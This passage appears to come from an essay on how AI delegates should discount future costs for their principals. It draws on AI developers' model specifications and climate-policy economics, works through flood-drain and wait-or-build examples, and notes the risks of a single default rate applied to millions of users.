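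Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude and uses it in training. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, although Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term well-being and to respect their right to make their own decisions, but doesn't set a discount rate.

A developer could use such a document to say how a delegate should find out its principal's patience and how firmly it should hold to the answer, though it would be strange to prescribe 2% for everybody. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguished between defaults that a user has to override explicitly and guidelines that context alone can override. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy basically unchanged in the new version. If patience were only a guideline, a chance remark about a stressful month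 could make a delegate less patient about the next forty years. A default that has to be overridden explicitly is safer, since some models became much less patient when researchers merely asked them to imagine living through a disaster.

### Where delegation differs from climate policy

An AI delegate can use different discount rates for different people's losses. Climate economists argue about people who can't speak for themselves, but many of a delegate's decisions affect only its principal. People are free, within reason, to be as impatient as they like with their own money, but they are much less free to be impatient with somebody else's future.

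Suppose $20,000 of the $50,000 in flood damage would fall on the family's tenants, and the family would be responsible for it. At the family's 6% discount rate, its own $30,000 is worth $2,900 today, and at Stern's 1.4%, the tenants' $20,000 is worth $11,500. The total is $14,400, so the delegate should install the $10,000 drains. Discounting all the damage at 6% would give only $4,900, less than the price of the drains. The family could still refuse the drains if it set aside enough money to compensate the tenants.

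A second difference is that an appraisal is advice, which ministers can ignore. De Ávila Peres quotes a finding by three economists that cost-benefit analysis has "played no more than a minor role in the design of climate policies". Stern's 1.4% discount rate could affect spending only after years of argument, bargaining and elections. An AI delegate with access to a bank account can act on its result within seconds.

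That makes it important to know when waiting is better. Suppose the city has an even chance of losing £200 million to the flood or losing nothing, and scientists will know which in twenty years. At a discount rate of 2%, building now has an expected value of £3.8 million after costs. Waiting, and building for £10 million only if the danger is real, has an expected value of £10.4 million. Waiting is also better at Stern's 1.4%, with an expected value of £21.1 million, compared with £14.9 million for building now.

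A very patient delegate should therefore wait, though an observer might mistake the delay for impatience. The answer changes if waiting closes off the option. At a 2% discount rate, the city should build now if new housing on the site would raise the later cost above about £30 million. Freeman and Groom likewise recommend analysing irreversible choices by the options they preserve or destroy, because changing the discount rate is a poor way to handle them.

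The third difference is scale. OpenAI's 2025 Spec refers to hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a million families with identical buildings let delegates from the same developer decide whether to install the drains. The drains break even at a discount rate of 4.1%, so with a default of 4% all the families would install them, at a total cost of $10 billion, and with a default of 4.2% none would. If the families chose separately, their mistakes would at least differ.

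Like a model's patience, a government's discount rate affects many decisions, but the British Treasury publishes and explains its rate. A developer may never have chosen its model's patience, and could change it for every user with an update meant to improve something else. Developers should measure a model's patience before each release and tell principals when it changes. If millions of delegates became more patient at once, they would save more of their principals' money, which would tend to lower the market returns that some delegates use to set their discount rates.
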